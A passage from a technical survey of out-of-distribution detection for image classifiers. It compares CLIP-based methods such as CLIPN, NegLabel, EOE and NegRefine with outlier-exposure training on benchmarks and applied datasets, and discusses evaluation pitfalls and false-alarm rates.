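| Places365 | 83.5 / 59.9 | 61.4 / 98.4 | 87.3 / 51.1 |

CLIPN's result on CIFAR-10 images is close to the original result, and it easily beats MCM on every dataset except house numbers. But MCM is a weak baseline here, since its average is lower than that of plain energy. The comparison is also not fully independent, because the energy figures for CIFAR-10 images match those of Wang and colleagues to two decimal places, which suggests that at least part of the table is copied.

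Methods that leave CLIP's encoders unchanged have since caught up with CLIPN. On the four ImageNet test sets, *OODD* (2025) reports an average FPR95 of 25.4% for NegLabel, which uses negative labels, and 31.1% for CLIPN.

### Medical and satellite images

Wang and colleagues did not know whether CLIPN would work on medical and satellite images, and list this as a limitation. Tests of other CLIP detectors give reason to doubt that it would.

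*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (Ju, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP-type models pre-trained on medical images and text. One task was to recognise diseases missing from the class list. For example, a model with the classes "normal" and "diabetic retinopathy" had to reject photographs of eyes with glaucoma. MCM's AUROC was between 54% and 56% on the three models compared, barely better than guessing. More detailed prompts, describing features such as the lesions and the part of the body, raised it to between 63% and 71%. Combining such prompts with fine-tuning on 50 images per class gave about 70% to 78%. Some models detected far-OOD inputs much more easily. A general CLIP model that could not classify the medical images still distinguished them from ordinary photographs with an AUROC of 99%.

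A "no glaucoma" text can help only if the encoders represent what glaucoma looks like, and they are unlikely to learn that from the web captions in CC-3M. For medical images, it would be better to start from a medical CLIP model and train its "no" encoder on medical captions. Quilt-1M, which has a million image-text pairs, would be suitable for pathology. However, the image-text loss treats a negated caption from one image as true of the other images in the batch, and many of these negations would be false because many slides may show the same disease. Leaving out pairs of images with the same diagnosis would remove most of these errors.

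Satellite images cause a different problem. De la Jara and colleagues found MCM close to chance on EuroSAT, a set of satellite tiles, because even ID tiles do not match one class name much better than the others. MaxLogit did better because it uses the strength of the best match, not its lead over the others. CLIPN's "no" probabilities might supply the missing information, but its class probabilities would be of little use, and its training set, CC-3M, was not designed to cover land seen from above. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RS-OOD*, consider existing detectors poorly suited to such images and use a vision-language model made for remote sensing instead.

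### What became of the "no" encoder

Researchers building on CLIPN have mostly kept the negation and dropped the second encoder. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) groups CLIPN with LSN, NegPrompt and CMA as methods built on "no" or "not" prompts. LSN and NegPrompt learn negative prompts for each known class, and NegPrompt learns them from ID images alone with CLIP's parameters frozen. *COOkeD* (2025) combines unchanged CLIP with classifiers trained on the ID data, without negation or a second text encoder. *TINS* (2026) builds on negative labels and learns what to reject while the detector is in use.

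## Using outlier words or learned prompts in place of a second encoder

Wang and colleagues used about three million captioned images to train CLIPN's second encoder. Another approach leaves both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and compares each image with additional text as well as the names of the known classes. The hard part is finding the right text without knowing what images the detector will be given.

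### Names taken from the test

In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan avoided that problem by using the test's own labels. They gave CLIP two lists of names, one for the known classes and one for the OOD classes. A softmax converts an image's similarities to all the names into probabilities, and the score is the total probability of the known names. For images of house numbers, the second list contained only the word "number".

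| ID images | OOD images | AUROC, known names only | AUROC, both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.5% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.2% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 93.1% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 96.9% | 99.95% |

The first two rows end at the same figure because they are the same test when the softmax includes both lists. The probabilities of the two lists add up to 1, so exchanging ID and OOD only reverses the ranking. For comparison, the researchers sorted the two sets of images by eye and reached about 96%.

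Getting these results requires the builder to know the name of every OOD class in the test. Fort and colleagues call using these names a very weak form of outlier exposure and suggest it when a team knows what the outliers are but has no pictures of them. For example, a clinic might be able to list the diseases its model doesn't cover. Later methods look for words that work without such a list.

### Negative labels from a dictionary

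NegLabel, from Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, takes its words from WordNet, a large database of English words. It uses only the nouns and adjectives, and keeps those that are least like the known classes. Write $\tilde e_i$ for CLIP's text vector of candidate word $i$ and $e_k$ for that of known class $k$. The distance of the candidate from the known classes is

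$$d_i = \text{5th percentile of } \{-\cos(\tilde e_i, e_k)\}_{k=1}^{K}$$

and NegLabel keeps the 10,000 words with the largest $d_i$. With three known classes (horse, dog, cat), the 5th percentile is almost the distance to the closest one. If "pony", "truck" and "violin" have similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 to their closest class names, their distances are about −0.9, −0.7 and −0.6. A builder who wanted two negative labels would get "violin" and "truck".

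With $s_i$ for an image's similarity to known class $i$ and $\tilde s_j$ for its similarity to negative label $j$, the score is

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\tilde s_j/\tau}}$$

This is Fort and colleagues' formula, with $M$ dictionary words in place of the true OOD names and a temperature of 0.01. Some made-up similarities show how it behaves.

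| Photograph | Horse, dog, cat | Truck, violin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.30, 0.22, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.15 | 1.000 |
| Truck | 0.22, 0.21, 0.20 | 0.29, 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Bus | 0.22, 0.21, 0.20 | 0.25, 0.15 | 0.070 |
| Donkey | 0.27, 0.21, 0.20 | 0.19, 0.15 | 1.000 |

The detector rejects the bus, even though "bus" is not on the list, because "truck" fits it better than any animal does. It accepts the donkey because the selection rule drops words that resemble a known class, and those are the words that would describe a near-OOD image.

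A long list also increases the chance of accidental matches. Suppose a horse photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to "horse" but 0.32 to an unrelated word. If the other words on the list have a negligible effect, the score falls to 0.12. NegLabel therefore splits the 10,000 words into 100 groups and averages the scores computed for each group. The unrelated word now lowers the score of only one group, and the average stays at 0.99. Averaging also reduces the effect of a single correct match, so the method depends on an OOD image fitting many of the negative labels better than it fits the known names.

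Jiang and colleagues tested each part with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as ID data and the same four OOD sets used to test CLIPN. ID images are again the positive class for FPR95.

| Words added to the class names | Groups | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None (MCM) | – | 43.9% |
| 10,000 at random | No | 34.8% |
| 10,000 selected | No | 28.2% |
| 10,000 selected | Yes | 25.4% |
| 1,000 selected | Yes | 36.1% |
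| 50,000 selected | Yes | 31.7% |

Random words already gave about half of the total gain over MCM, although the scoring formula changed at the same time and may account for some of that gain. Adding more words helped only up to a point.

The paper's theory helps explain why. It counts how many of the $M$ negative labels match an image and assumes that each one matches independently, with probability $p_1$ for ID images and a higher probability $p_2$ for OOD images. If $p_1$ is 2% and $p_2$ is 3%, an ID image matches about 20 of 1,000 words and an OOD image about 30. These counts overlap so much that a threshold keeping 95% of ID images also accepts 31% of OOD images. With 10,000 words, the averages are 200 and 300, and the share of OOD images accepted falls to a few in a million. Real results are much worse than this because thousands of dictionary words overlap in meaning, so they don't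 provide independent evidence, and every extension of the list adds words closer to the known classes.

The gain varied by test set. FPR95 fell from 32.2% to 1.9% on the plant photographs of iNaturalist, about two fifths of the total improvement, but only from 46.2% to 35.6% on Places. Much of this difference is probably because WordNet contains many plant names. A general dictionary may not help as much when the unknown inputs are machine parts or skin lesions.

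NegLabel needs no training and no outlier or ID images, and selecting the words takes a few minutes. It still depends on WordNet and CLIP's pre-training. With the settings unchanged, mean FPR95 ranged from 23.6% to 39.7% across eight CLIP-like models, so the choice of pre-trained model matters about as much as the choice of words.

### Words from a language model

A language model can propose outlier words that suit the known classes. This is the approach of EOE, by Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They used GPT-3.5 with a different prompt for each kind of task:

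- For far-OOD detection, the model sorts the known classes into broad categories, then lists things that look like those categories but have no direct relation to them. It supplies 500 names.
- For near-OOD detection, it names three visually similar things for each known class.
- For fine-grained detection, where all classes belong to one family such as birds, it lists 500 members of the family that are not among the known classes.

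The score is the highest probability among the $K$ known names minus a fraction of the highest probability among the $L$ imagined ones:

$$S_{\text{EOE}}(x) = \max_{i \le K} p_i(x) - \beta \max_{K < j \le K+L} p_j(x)$$

The probabilities come from a softmax over all $K+L$ names at a temperature of 1, and $\beta$ is 0.25. The second term accounts for most of the improvement. At that temperature, similarities between 0.1 and 0.3 become nearly equal probabilities, so adding names to the softmax alone hardly changes how images are ranked. On ImageNet, 500 extra names reduced mean FPR95 from 42.8% to 37.5% with $\beta$ at 0, and to 30.1% with $\beta$ at 0.25.

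The imagined names seldom match the real unknown classes, but they can still help detect them. In one test, the language model proposed "submarine", and CLIP matched photographs of steam locomotives to that word instead of to any of the known classes. Detection got worse when Cao and colleagues asked for unrelated or dissimilar things instead of visually similar ones. The choice of language model mattered less, and the small open model LLaMA2-7B had a lower FPR95 than GPT-3.5 on a ten-class test.

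They also ran CLIP with the true names of the OOD classes, as Fort and colleagues had done. Comparing against this run gives an idea of how much better the outlier words could be. All figures are FPR95.

| Known classes | OOD images | MCM | EOE | True OOD names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Places | 44.7% | 30.2% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet | Textures | 57.9% | 57.5% | 24.3% |
| 20 ImageNet classes | 10 similar classes | 17.4% | 13.9% | 0.2% |
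| 50 dishes | 51 other dishes | 43.4% | 38.0% | 11.3% |
| 100 bird species | 100 other species | 83.6% | 74.7% | 61.2% |

On most rows, EOE closes less than half of the gap between MCM and using the true names. With birds, the detector accepted 61% of the unknown ones even when every unknown species was on the list, because CLIP can't tell many of the species apart. No choice of words can fix that unless the encoders change. Near-OOD images also remain a problem at ImageNet's scale. EOE lowered FPR95 only from 88.7% to 86.0% on SSB-Hard, and from 79.4% to 73.6% on NINCO, a set of hand-checked OOD images.

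EOE and NegLabel reported results on the same four ImageNet test sets, and their figures for MCM differ by only about a point. NegLabel has the better average (25.4% against EOE's 30.1%, where lower is better) because it does better on plants and textures. The two are level on SUN, and EOE is ahead by five points on Places. Someone building a detector could easily try both word lists.

Adding outlier words also makes CLIP detectors less sensitive to changes in style. With line drawings of ImageNet's classes as the ID images, MCM's mean FPR95 rose to 70.1%, while EOE's was 42.9%. A drawing of a husky may match several dog breeds about equally well, which lowers MCM's score, but it still matches those breeds better than an added word such as "submarine".

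EOE's outside knowledge comes from the language model's training text, in addition to CLIP's pre-training. If the known classes are too specialised or too new, the language model may produce no useful suggestions. Cao and colleagues recommend prompting it beforehand to check whether it has information about the classes, and falling back on MCM if it doesn't. Choosing among their three prompts also requires knowing which kind of OOD input to expect, though using the far-OOD prompt for every task still beat MCM in most cases.

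### Removing negative labels that match ID images

NegLabel's selection rule can select words that describe a known class. With a thousand classes, the 5th percentile is roughly the distance to the 50th-closest name, so a word can almost duplicate one class and still pass if it is far from nearly all the others. *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) gives examples of ordinary ID images that match a negative label better than their own class. One photograph of a daisy has a similarity of 0.319 to "daisy" but 0.348 to "blue-eyed african daisy", which is on the negative list. CLIP tends to score the more specific name higher. Proper nouns cause similar errors. A photograph of a beach outside Costa Rica scores 0.275 for "beach" and 0.315 for "costa rica".

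NegRefine starts from the word list of CSP, an extension of NegLabel that also combines adjectives with general nouns to make labels such as "pinnate-leaved item". It then uses a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, to identify and remove labels that are proper nouns or subcategories of any of the ten known classes closest to them. The proper-noun check removed 1,749 labels, about a fifth of the list, and the subcategory check removed 307. In the ablation, removing the subcategories reduced mean FPR95 by 0.9 points, compared with 0.6 for the proper nouns, even though there were far fewer subcategories.

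Filtering doesn't help with an image that really does match both lists, such as a bee on a sunflower. For these images, Ansari and colleagues join a known name $y_i$ and a negative label $\tilde y_j$ into one phrase, "$y_i$ and $\tilde y_j$", and check whether the phrase fits better than the negative label alone:

$$S_{\text{MM}}(x) = \max_{i,j}\frac{e^{s(y_i\text{ and }\tilde y_j)/\tau}}{e^{s(y_i\text{ and }\tilde y_j)/\tau}+e^{s(\tilde y_j)/\tau}}$$

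where $s$ is the image's similarity to the text in brackets. They try the five best-matching names from each list, which gives 25 phrases per image, and add twice this score to NegLabel's. A leaf-shaped necklace has a similarity of 0.291 to "pinnate-leaved item" and 0.340 to "necklace and pinnate-leaved item", so that pair scores 0.99. In an OOD example from NINCO, the joint phrase also fitted better, but only by 0.016, which gives 0.83. NegLabel's score can't exceed 1, so that image's total is at most 2.66 and falls short of the threshold of 2.85.

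Ansari and colleagues avoided three of the four usual ImageNet test sets because many of their images are not OOD. An earlier manual check of a sample found that 59.5% of the Places images and 25.6% of the Textures images belonged to an ImageNet class, and Ansari and colleagues found 26.2% in SUN. If the sample is typical, a detector that treated such images like any other ID image would accept well over half of Places. The 13.2% that Cao and colleagues reached with the true Places names therefore can't reflect good detection alone, and small differences between methods on Places mean little.

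The replacement sets give a cleaner comparison. "Clean" contains the images that the manual check confirmed as OOD. Every detector in the table uses a CLIP model with the same architecture, and all columns except the last show FPR95.

| Detector | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | Clean | NINCO | Mean FPR95 | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOC | 91.0% | 70.0% | 81.1% | 78.7% | 80.2% | 75.2% |
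| MCM | 32.2% | 41.0% | 57.8% | 79.3% | 52.6% | 86.0% |
| NegLabel | 1.9% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 68.7% | 35.1% | 89.3% |
| CSP | 1.5% | 28.9% | 38.8% | 68.7% | 34.5% | 90.0% |
| NegRefine | 1.5% | 23.9% | 33.2% | 62.0% | 30.1% | 91.8% |

NegLabel's advantage over MCM remains on the cleaner images, and NegRefine adds a further five points. Filtering alone and the joint phrases alone each gave more than half of NegRefine's gain over CSP, so a builder can keep just the filter to avoid encoding 25 new phrases for every image. With only ten known classes, NegRefine did slightly worse than CSP, probably because the errors it corrects are rare there. NegRefine relies on the most outside knowledge of these methods, since it needs WordNet, a language model and CLIP.

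*NegAS* (2026) extends the use of negative labels from whole images to object detection, where a model has to find and name each object in a picture. It uses a language model to propose negative labels based on the known categories, then compares their CLIP-style text vectors with those of every known category to choose which labels to keep. Its results can't be ranked against those above because the task is different.

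### No fair comparison with CLIPN yet

NegLabel's published lead over CLIPN on ImageNet has the same weakness as CLIPN's lead over MCM, because the two methods appear to start from different weights. Jiang and colleagues reprinted CLIPN's original figures, which came from LAION weights, while NegLabel appears to use OpenAI's. Cao and colleagues state that EOE uses OpenAI's weights, but their CLIPN result on iNaturalist is within 0.02 points of the one Ansari and colleagues report, so both teams probably ran the released CLIPN model, which also started from LAION weights. NegLabel needs no training, so running it on CLIPN's starting weights would take little work and would show whether its lead holds when both methods start from the same weights.

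### Text as training outliers

Textual outlier exposure, presented at NeurIPS 2023, uses outlier text during training, whereas the methods above use outlier words only when they score an image. CLIP places images and text in the same vector space, so a phrase's vector can replace an outlier image's vector when a classifier learns what to reject. The text can be single words, descriptions of what a thing looks like, or whole captions. Text worked best when it was close to the ID data and described visible features.

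Using text as outliers removes the need for outlier photographs, but the text must still come from a source such as a language model or a captioning model, which has training data of its own. The classifier may also learn the wrong distinction. Even a matching image and caption usually have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, so text vectors lie well away from image vectors. A classifier could reduce its outlier loss by learning to recognise text, which would be useless in a detector that receives only images. Testing it on a few real OOD images would reveal the problem.

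### Prompts learned from ID images

Several methods freeze both encoders and train only prompt vectors like those in CLIPN, so they have very few trainable parameters. None of them uses an outlier set, and they differ mainly in where they get negative examples instead.

LoCoOp takes its negatives from the ID images themselves. CLIP's image encoder produces one vector for the whole image and one for each small patch, of which there are 196 in the ViT-B/16 model. In a photograph of a horse, many patches show only grass or sky. LoCoOp picks patches for which "horse" is not among CLIP's top predictions and trains the prompt so that they match no class in particular, much as OE does with whole outlier images. It needs 1 to 16 labelled images per class. For ImageNet, 16 per class means 16,000 images, just over 1% of the training set.

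ID-like takes random crops from one or four ID images per class. It treats crops that match their class name well as ID examples and the poor matches as outliers, then learns extra prompts to describe the outliers. These outliers tend to resemble ID data closely because they come from the same photographs, and this resemblance is meant to help with near-OOD inputs.

LSN and NegPrompt learn negative prompts, with meanings such as "not a horse". LSN trains a separate negative prompt for each class to represent features that the class lacks. NegPrompt learns prompts that mean the opposite of the known classes. Both need labelled images of the known classes, and the images of one class can serve as negative examples for another.

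If a photograph contains more than one known class, patches and crops can be wrongly labeled as outliers. For example, when a dog stands beside a horse, the patches that show the dog may be used as outliers even though "dog" is a known class. If the negatives instead come from other known classes, and all of those are animals, a prompt for "not a horse" trains on dogs and cats but never on a truck. The method then has to rely on CLIP to generalize the prompt to objects such as trucks.

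These four methods come closest to using no external data beyond CLIP's pre-training, but they are not zero-shot, because they need labelled ID images and retraining when the classes change. Ansari and colleagues left such methods out of their comparison for that reason. Someone with labelled images can combine learned prompts with outlier words, as LAPT does by tuning the prompts in which NegLabel places its words.

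## Testing the detector and counting what the external data cost

A detector trained on outliers can do well in a test because the test images resemble its training outliers. Suppose a builder trains an animal classifier to reject 500 photographs of trucks and then tests it on 500 other photographs of trucks. No image appears twice, but the test only measures how well the classifier recognises trucks, so the builder still doesn't know whether it would reject a photograph of a boat.

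The first version of the OpenOOD benchmark had this fault, because some of its training outliers and OOD test images came from the same classes. In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues made sure that the training outliers, the OOD tuning images and the OOD test images share no classes. For CIFAR, they started from the 800 ImageNet classes not in Tiny ImageNet, one of the test sets, and removed 203 related to CIFAR's classes. The remaining 597 form an outlier set called TIN-597. For ImageNet-200, the outliers are the other 800 ImageNet classes. They did not test outlier training with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID data, because they could hardly find outliers that did not overlap the test sets.

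A builder can follow the same rules on a smaller scale:

1. Divide the OOD images by class into training, validation and test groups before any training. Use the validation group to choose settings such as the loss weight, and the test group only once.
2. Hold back two sets of ID images, one to set the threshold and one to count false alarms.
3. Report near-OOD and far-OOD results separately. Include a near-OOD set from the same source as the ID data, so that the detector can't succeed by recognising the source.
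4. Run the best available detector that uses no outliers on the same test images, after tuning it on the same validation group.
5. Train again with a second outlier set from a different source. If the results change more than they did between methods, the choice of method matters less than the choice of outliers.
6. Compare ID accuracy before and after outlier training, and count how many correctly classified ID images the detector rejects.

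Step 4 takes some work because no single detector is best on every dataset. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (Novello, Prudent and colleagues, 2024) studied 28 scores computed from finished classifiers and found that several capture different information, so combining them significantly improved detection. In the simplest combination, each score votes using its own threshold, the majority decides, and ties count as OOD. With two scores, one vote is therefore enough to reject an input. If each score alone flags 5% of ID images, the pair flags between 5% and 10%, so a builder has to set the thresholds again for the combination. Novello and colleagues therefore divide their held-out ID images into three parts, one to calibrate each combination, one to choose among combinations and one for the final test.

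### OpenOOD with and without outliers

The table gives AUROC from OpenOOD v1.5. The last column shows a different detector in each row, picked after seeing the results.

| Test | MSP | OE | A strong detector without an outlier set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 88.0% | 94.8% | 92.7% (RotPred) |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 90.7% | 96.0% | 96.7% (LogitNorm) |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 80.3% | 88.3% | 81.1% (largest logit) |
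| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 77.8% | 81.4% | 85.7% (G-ODIN) |
| ImageNet-200, near-OOD | 83.3% | 84.8% | 83.7% (MSP with a tuned temperature) |
| ImageNet-200, far-OOD | 90.1% | 89.0% | 93.9% (ASH) |

RotPred also trains the network to recognise how an image has been rotated, LogitNorm keeps the norm of the logits fixed during training, and G-ODIN changes the classifier's output layer. ASH simplifies the features of a trained classifier without retraining it.

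In all three cases, OE was ahead on near-OOD inputs and behind on far-OOD inputs. A builder has to pick one detector in advance, so the last column overstates how well the methods without outliers would perform in practice. But LogitNorm alone matched or beat OE on far-OOD inputs, with 96.7%, 81.5% and 93.0%. On this evidence, there is little reason to collect outliers for far-OOD detection.

Zhang and colleagues attribute OE's near-OOD lead on CIFAR-100 to the similarity between TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. Both consist of ImageNet photographs, whereas the CIFAR images come from 80 Million Tiny Images. A network can therefore lower its outlier loss by learning to tell ImageNet pictures from CIFAR pictures, regardless of what they show. This also helps it reject Tiny ImageNet, even if that set shares no classes with TIN-597.

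The second near-OOD set for CIFAR-100 is CIFAR-10, which has the same source as the ID data. OE's published score of 88.3% is the average over Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10. If OE scored 100% on Tiny ImageNet, its score on CIFAR-10 would be only 76.6%, below MSP's average of 80.3%. We therefore can't tell from the average whether OE helped detect CIFAR-10 images at all, and in tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, outlier training made it harder to distinguish CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues publish the scores for each test set online, and these are a better guide than the average for anyone who wants to rely on OE for near-OOD detection.

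ImageNet-200 is a fairer test because its ID images and training outliers both come from ImageNet, so a detector can't tell them apart by their source. OE improved near-OOD AUROC on this benchmark by 1.5 points over MSP. Results varied by less than 0.2 points between training runs, so the gain is real but small. RegMixup, which trains the classifier on blends of its own ID images as well as the originals, gained about half as much without outliers. Its AUROC was 84.1% on near-OOD inputs and 90.8% on far-OOD inputs, and its ID accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 85.8% for OE.

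Other ways of using the same outliers did worse than OE. MixOE's near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 88.7%, only slightly above MSP's. UDG, which sorts unlabelled images into clusters, scored below MSP on both groups of ImageNet-200 tests. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 86.4% to 68.1%, a loss that detection scores don't measure.

### Diseased apple leaves

Benchmarks built from CIFAR and ImageNet differ greatly from most real uses. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tested outlier training on 15,675 photographs of apple leaves, divided into healthy leaves and four diseases. The classifier was a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet. The outliers were 1,600 photographs from ImageNet-O, a collection of images outside ImageNet's thousand classes that tend to fool ImageNet classifiers. The far-OOD tests used cars and textures, and the near-OOD test used flowers.

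| Training and score | Outliers in training | Balanced accuracy | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers | FPR95, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, MSP | No | 93.4% | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary training, energy | No | 93.4% | 51.6% | 77.7% | 40.4% | 99.6% |
| Separate yes/no output for each class | No | 94.2% | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% | 74.5% |
| OE, MSP | Yes | 93.6% | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% | 84.7% |
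| Energy margins, energy | Yes | 92.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 21.2% |
| WOODS | Yes, mixed with ID images | 91.6% | 77.7% | 87.4% | 76.2% | 84.7% |
| Reject class | Yes | 94.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the five classes. Shah does not specify which group counts as positive for FPR95, so the FPR95 values are comparable only with each other.

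The third row is a better baseline for OE than MSP, which OE beat by a wide margin. In that row, the classifier has a separate yes/no output for each class instead of a softmax, so all five outputs can be low at once. This change needs no outliers, yet it came within about three points of OE's AUROC on flowers and had a lower FPR95. Shah also scored the ordinary classifier by an image's distance to its five nearest training images in feature space, which gave an AUROC of 81% on flowers. On the near-OOD test, OE's 1,600 outliers therefore added very little beyond what a better score could get from the ID data.

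Energy margins did much better with the same outliers, reaching an AUROC of 95% on flowers. When Shah scored the fine-tuned network by distance, the AUROC was 98%, compared with 81% for the same distance score without outliers. This is good evidence that outliers can help, although accuracy fell by about one point.

The reject class was nearly perfect, but Shah leaves it out of the ranking as an upper bound because it treats OOD inputs as a known, labelled class from the start. Still, it was trained on the same 1,600 photographs as OE and energy margins, so it needed no more external data. A more serious concern is that none of the three OOD test sets consists of leaves, so a detector can pass by rejecting everything that does not look like an apple leaf. A grower is more likely to photograph a leaf with a disease that the classifier does not know. Shah removed several rare classes from the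 original dataset, and those images would make a harder and more useful near-OOD test.

Shah's table gives MSP's AUROC on flowers as 41.5%, but the text gives 58%. The two add up to almost 100%, so one was probably computed with the scores reversed. The text calls energy without retraining a meaningful improvement over MSP, but the table shows a gain of 3.4 points on cars, almost no gain on textures and a small loss on flowers. The 400 validation outliers come from the same collection as the 1,600 training outliers, and Shah does not mention separating them by class.

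Shah's account of the training problems may be more useful to someone building a detector than the scores. OE failed to converge reliably when Shah trained it from scratch on about 10,000 images, although Hendrycks and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 result by training from scratch. Fine-tuning an already trained classifier with a much lower learning rate solved this. WOODS was harder to train. The weight on its outlier loss kept growing until validation accuracy fell by 20%, and Shah had to cap that weight, lower one of the learning rates a hundredfold and allow more false alarms. Published comparisons seldom include the days that such tuning takes.

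### Training on one kind of shift and testing on another

The test sets for the apple leaves came from different collections than the outliers. *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) separates test data from outliers more strictly, using 158 datasets of measurements over time, such as heart recordings, sounds and movements. Each dataset serves in turn as the ID data and all the others as OOD. Datasets from the same kind of measurement as the ID data count as near-OOD, and the rest as far-OOD. A model tested on near-OOD data trains only on far-OOD outliers, and vice versa.

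The paper's own method, HyperTF, turns each time series into two vectors, one for how it changes over time and one for its frequencies, and scores new inputs by their distance from the ID training data. The table gives the share of OOD series that HyperTF accepted when it accepted 95% of ID series. The data come from two archives, UCR, whose series have one channel each, and UEA, whose series have several.

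| HyperTF | UCR, near | UCR, far | UEA, near | UEA, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without outliers | 12.91% | 2.12% | 6.05% | 3.30% |
| With outliers | 12.56% | 1.90% | 4.94% | 4.21% |
| With outliers and MixOE blending | 12.54% | 1.92% | 4.88% | 3.03% |

Outliers helped in three of the four tests, by about one point at most, and made the fourth worse until blending added variety. They also hurt ordinary classification. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 82.5% to 79.1% on UCR and from 81.7% to 80.7% on UEA. Rejecting a third of a percentage point more of the near-OOD inputs does not justify losing more than three points of F1 on ordinary inputs.

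The choice of score mattered far more. On an ordinary classifier trained without outliers, replacing MSP with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the features vary together, cut near-OOD errors from 67.0% to 15.8% on UCR and from 62.5% to 18.2% on UEA. Adding OE but still scoring with MSP raised the errors to 72.6% on UCR and 76.1% on UEA. OE can evidently make detection worse when the available outliers differ in kind from the test inputs.

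Copying channels may make the OOD data too easy to detect. A model built for six channels cannot process a series with two, so Lunardi and colleagues copy the existing channels until there are enough. Real recordings seldom contain exact copies, so a detector could reject these series for the copying alone, and training it on outliers with the same copies would make this more likely. The UCR results do not have this problem because those series have only one channel.

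The near and far figures also come from different models, because each group needs its own training run. A builder who adopts the protocol can use the crossed runs to estimate how well outlier training generalizes to unfamiliar inputs, then train the final detector on all the outliers.

### From a benchmark score to a day's alarms

The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on how common OOD inputs are, but AUROC and FPR95 do not. In its best result on ImageNet, CLIPN kept 95% of ID images and accepted 31.1% of OOD images. If 10,000 images arrive and 100 of them are OOD, a detector with those rates catches 69 of the 100. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 ID images, which is 495 false alarms, so about 12% of its 564 alarms are correct.

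In general, if a share $\pi$ of the inputs is OOD and the detector flags a share $a$ of ID inputs and accepts a share $b$ of OOD inputs, the proportion of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi(1-b)}{\pi(1-b) + (1-\pi)a}$$

With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.311$, the result changes a great deal with $\pi$:

| OOD inputs among 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 500 | 1.4% |
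| 100 | 69 | 495 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 689 | 450 | 60% |
| 5,000 | 3,445 | 250 | 93% |

A benchmark with as many OOD images as ID images corresponds to the last row, which few applications will resemble.

If 100 of 10,000 images are OOD, MCM's published FPR95 of 42.7% means it catches 57 of them, compared with 69 for CLIPN, and each detector raises 495 false alarms. Even a detector that caught all 100 with the same number of false alarms would be right in only 17% of its alarms. If a person needs 30 seconds to check an alarm, CLIPN's 564 alarms take 4.7 hours, about 4.1 of them spent on ordinary images.

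A threshold that keeps more ID inputs produces fewer false alarms. Keeping 99% would leave 99 false alarms, and if the detector still caught half of the OOD images, about one alarm in three would be correct. FPR95 doesn't measure how many OOD images the detector would catch at that threshold, so a builder who expects OOD inputs to be rare should also measure the catch rate with 99% and 99.9% of ID inputs kept.

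The false alarm rate is an estimate. OpenOOD sets aside 1,000 ID images for validation on CIFAR. A threshold that flags 5% of them could flag 3.6% to 6.4% of new ID images, or about 360 to 630 of the 9,900. The catch rate is also uncertain when the OOD test set is small. With only 100 OOD images, a measured error of 31% could be anywhere from 22% to 40%, a range about one and a half times as wide as the gap between CLIPN and MCM. False alarms will also rise if photographs in use are darker or blurrier than the ones that set the threshold, so recounting them after the detector has run for a few weeks is worthwhile.

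### What the training costs

Fine-tuning with OE takes little computing. With the batches that Liu and colleagues used, 128 ID images and 256 outliers, each step processes three times as many images as ordinary training. Ten epochs therefore take about as much computing as thirty ordinary ones, or 30% of the computing used to train a classifier for 100 epochs beforehand. Fine-tuning changes all the classifier's weights, about 11 million in a ResNet-18. Shah ran every apple-leaf experiment on a single Apple M2 chip. The greater burden is the time people spend finding, checking and cleaning the outliers, and a new list of classes means cleaning and training again.

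Making outliers from the ID data avoids the need to collect external data but can require more computation. Zhang and colleagues did not have enough computing power to run two such methods, VOS and NPOS, on the full ImageNet. BootOOD, from Wang, Qin and colleagues, adds a second training phase after the classifier has been trained.

CLIPN trains a second text encoder, the "no" encoder, which has 37.8 million parameters for CLIP's ViT-B-32 model and 85.1 million for the larger ViT-L-14. In the CLIPN paper, Wang and colleagues report that with ViT-B-32, each training step took 36% less time and used 29% less memory than a CLIP training step. With ViT-L-14, it took 59% less time and used 65% less memory. CLIPN does more computation than CLIP when it processes a batch, because it runs three encoders instead of two. It then saves time because only the "no" encoder and its prompts need gradients.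 At 64 images per step, training the larger CLIP model ran out of memory on a 24 GB graphics card, while CLIPN needed 8.3 GB.

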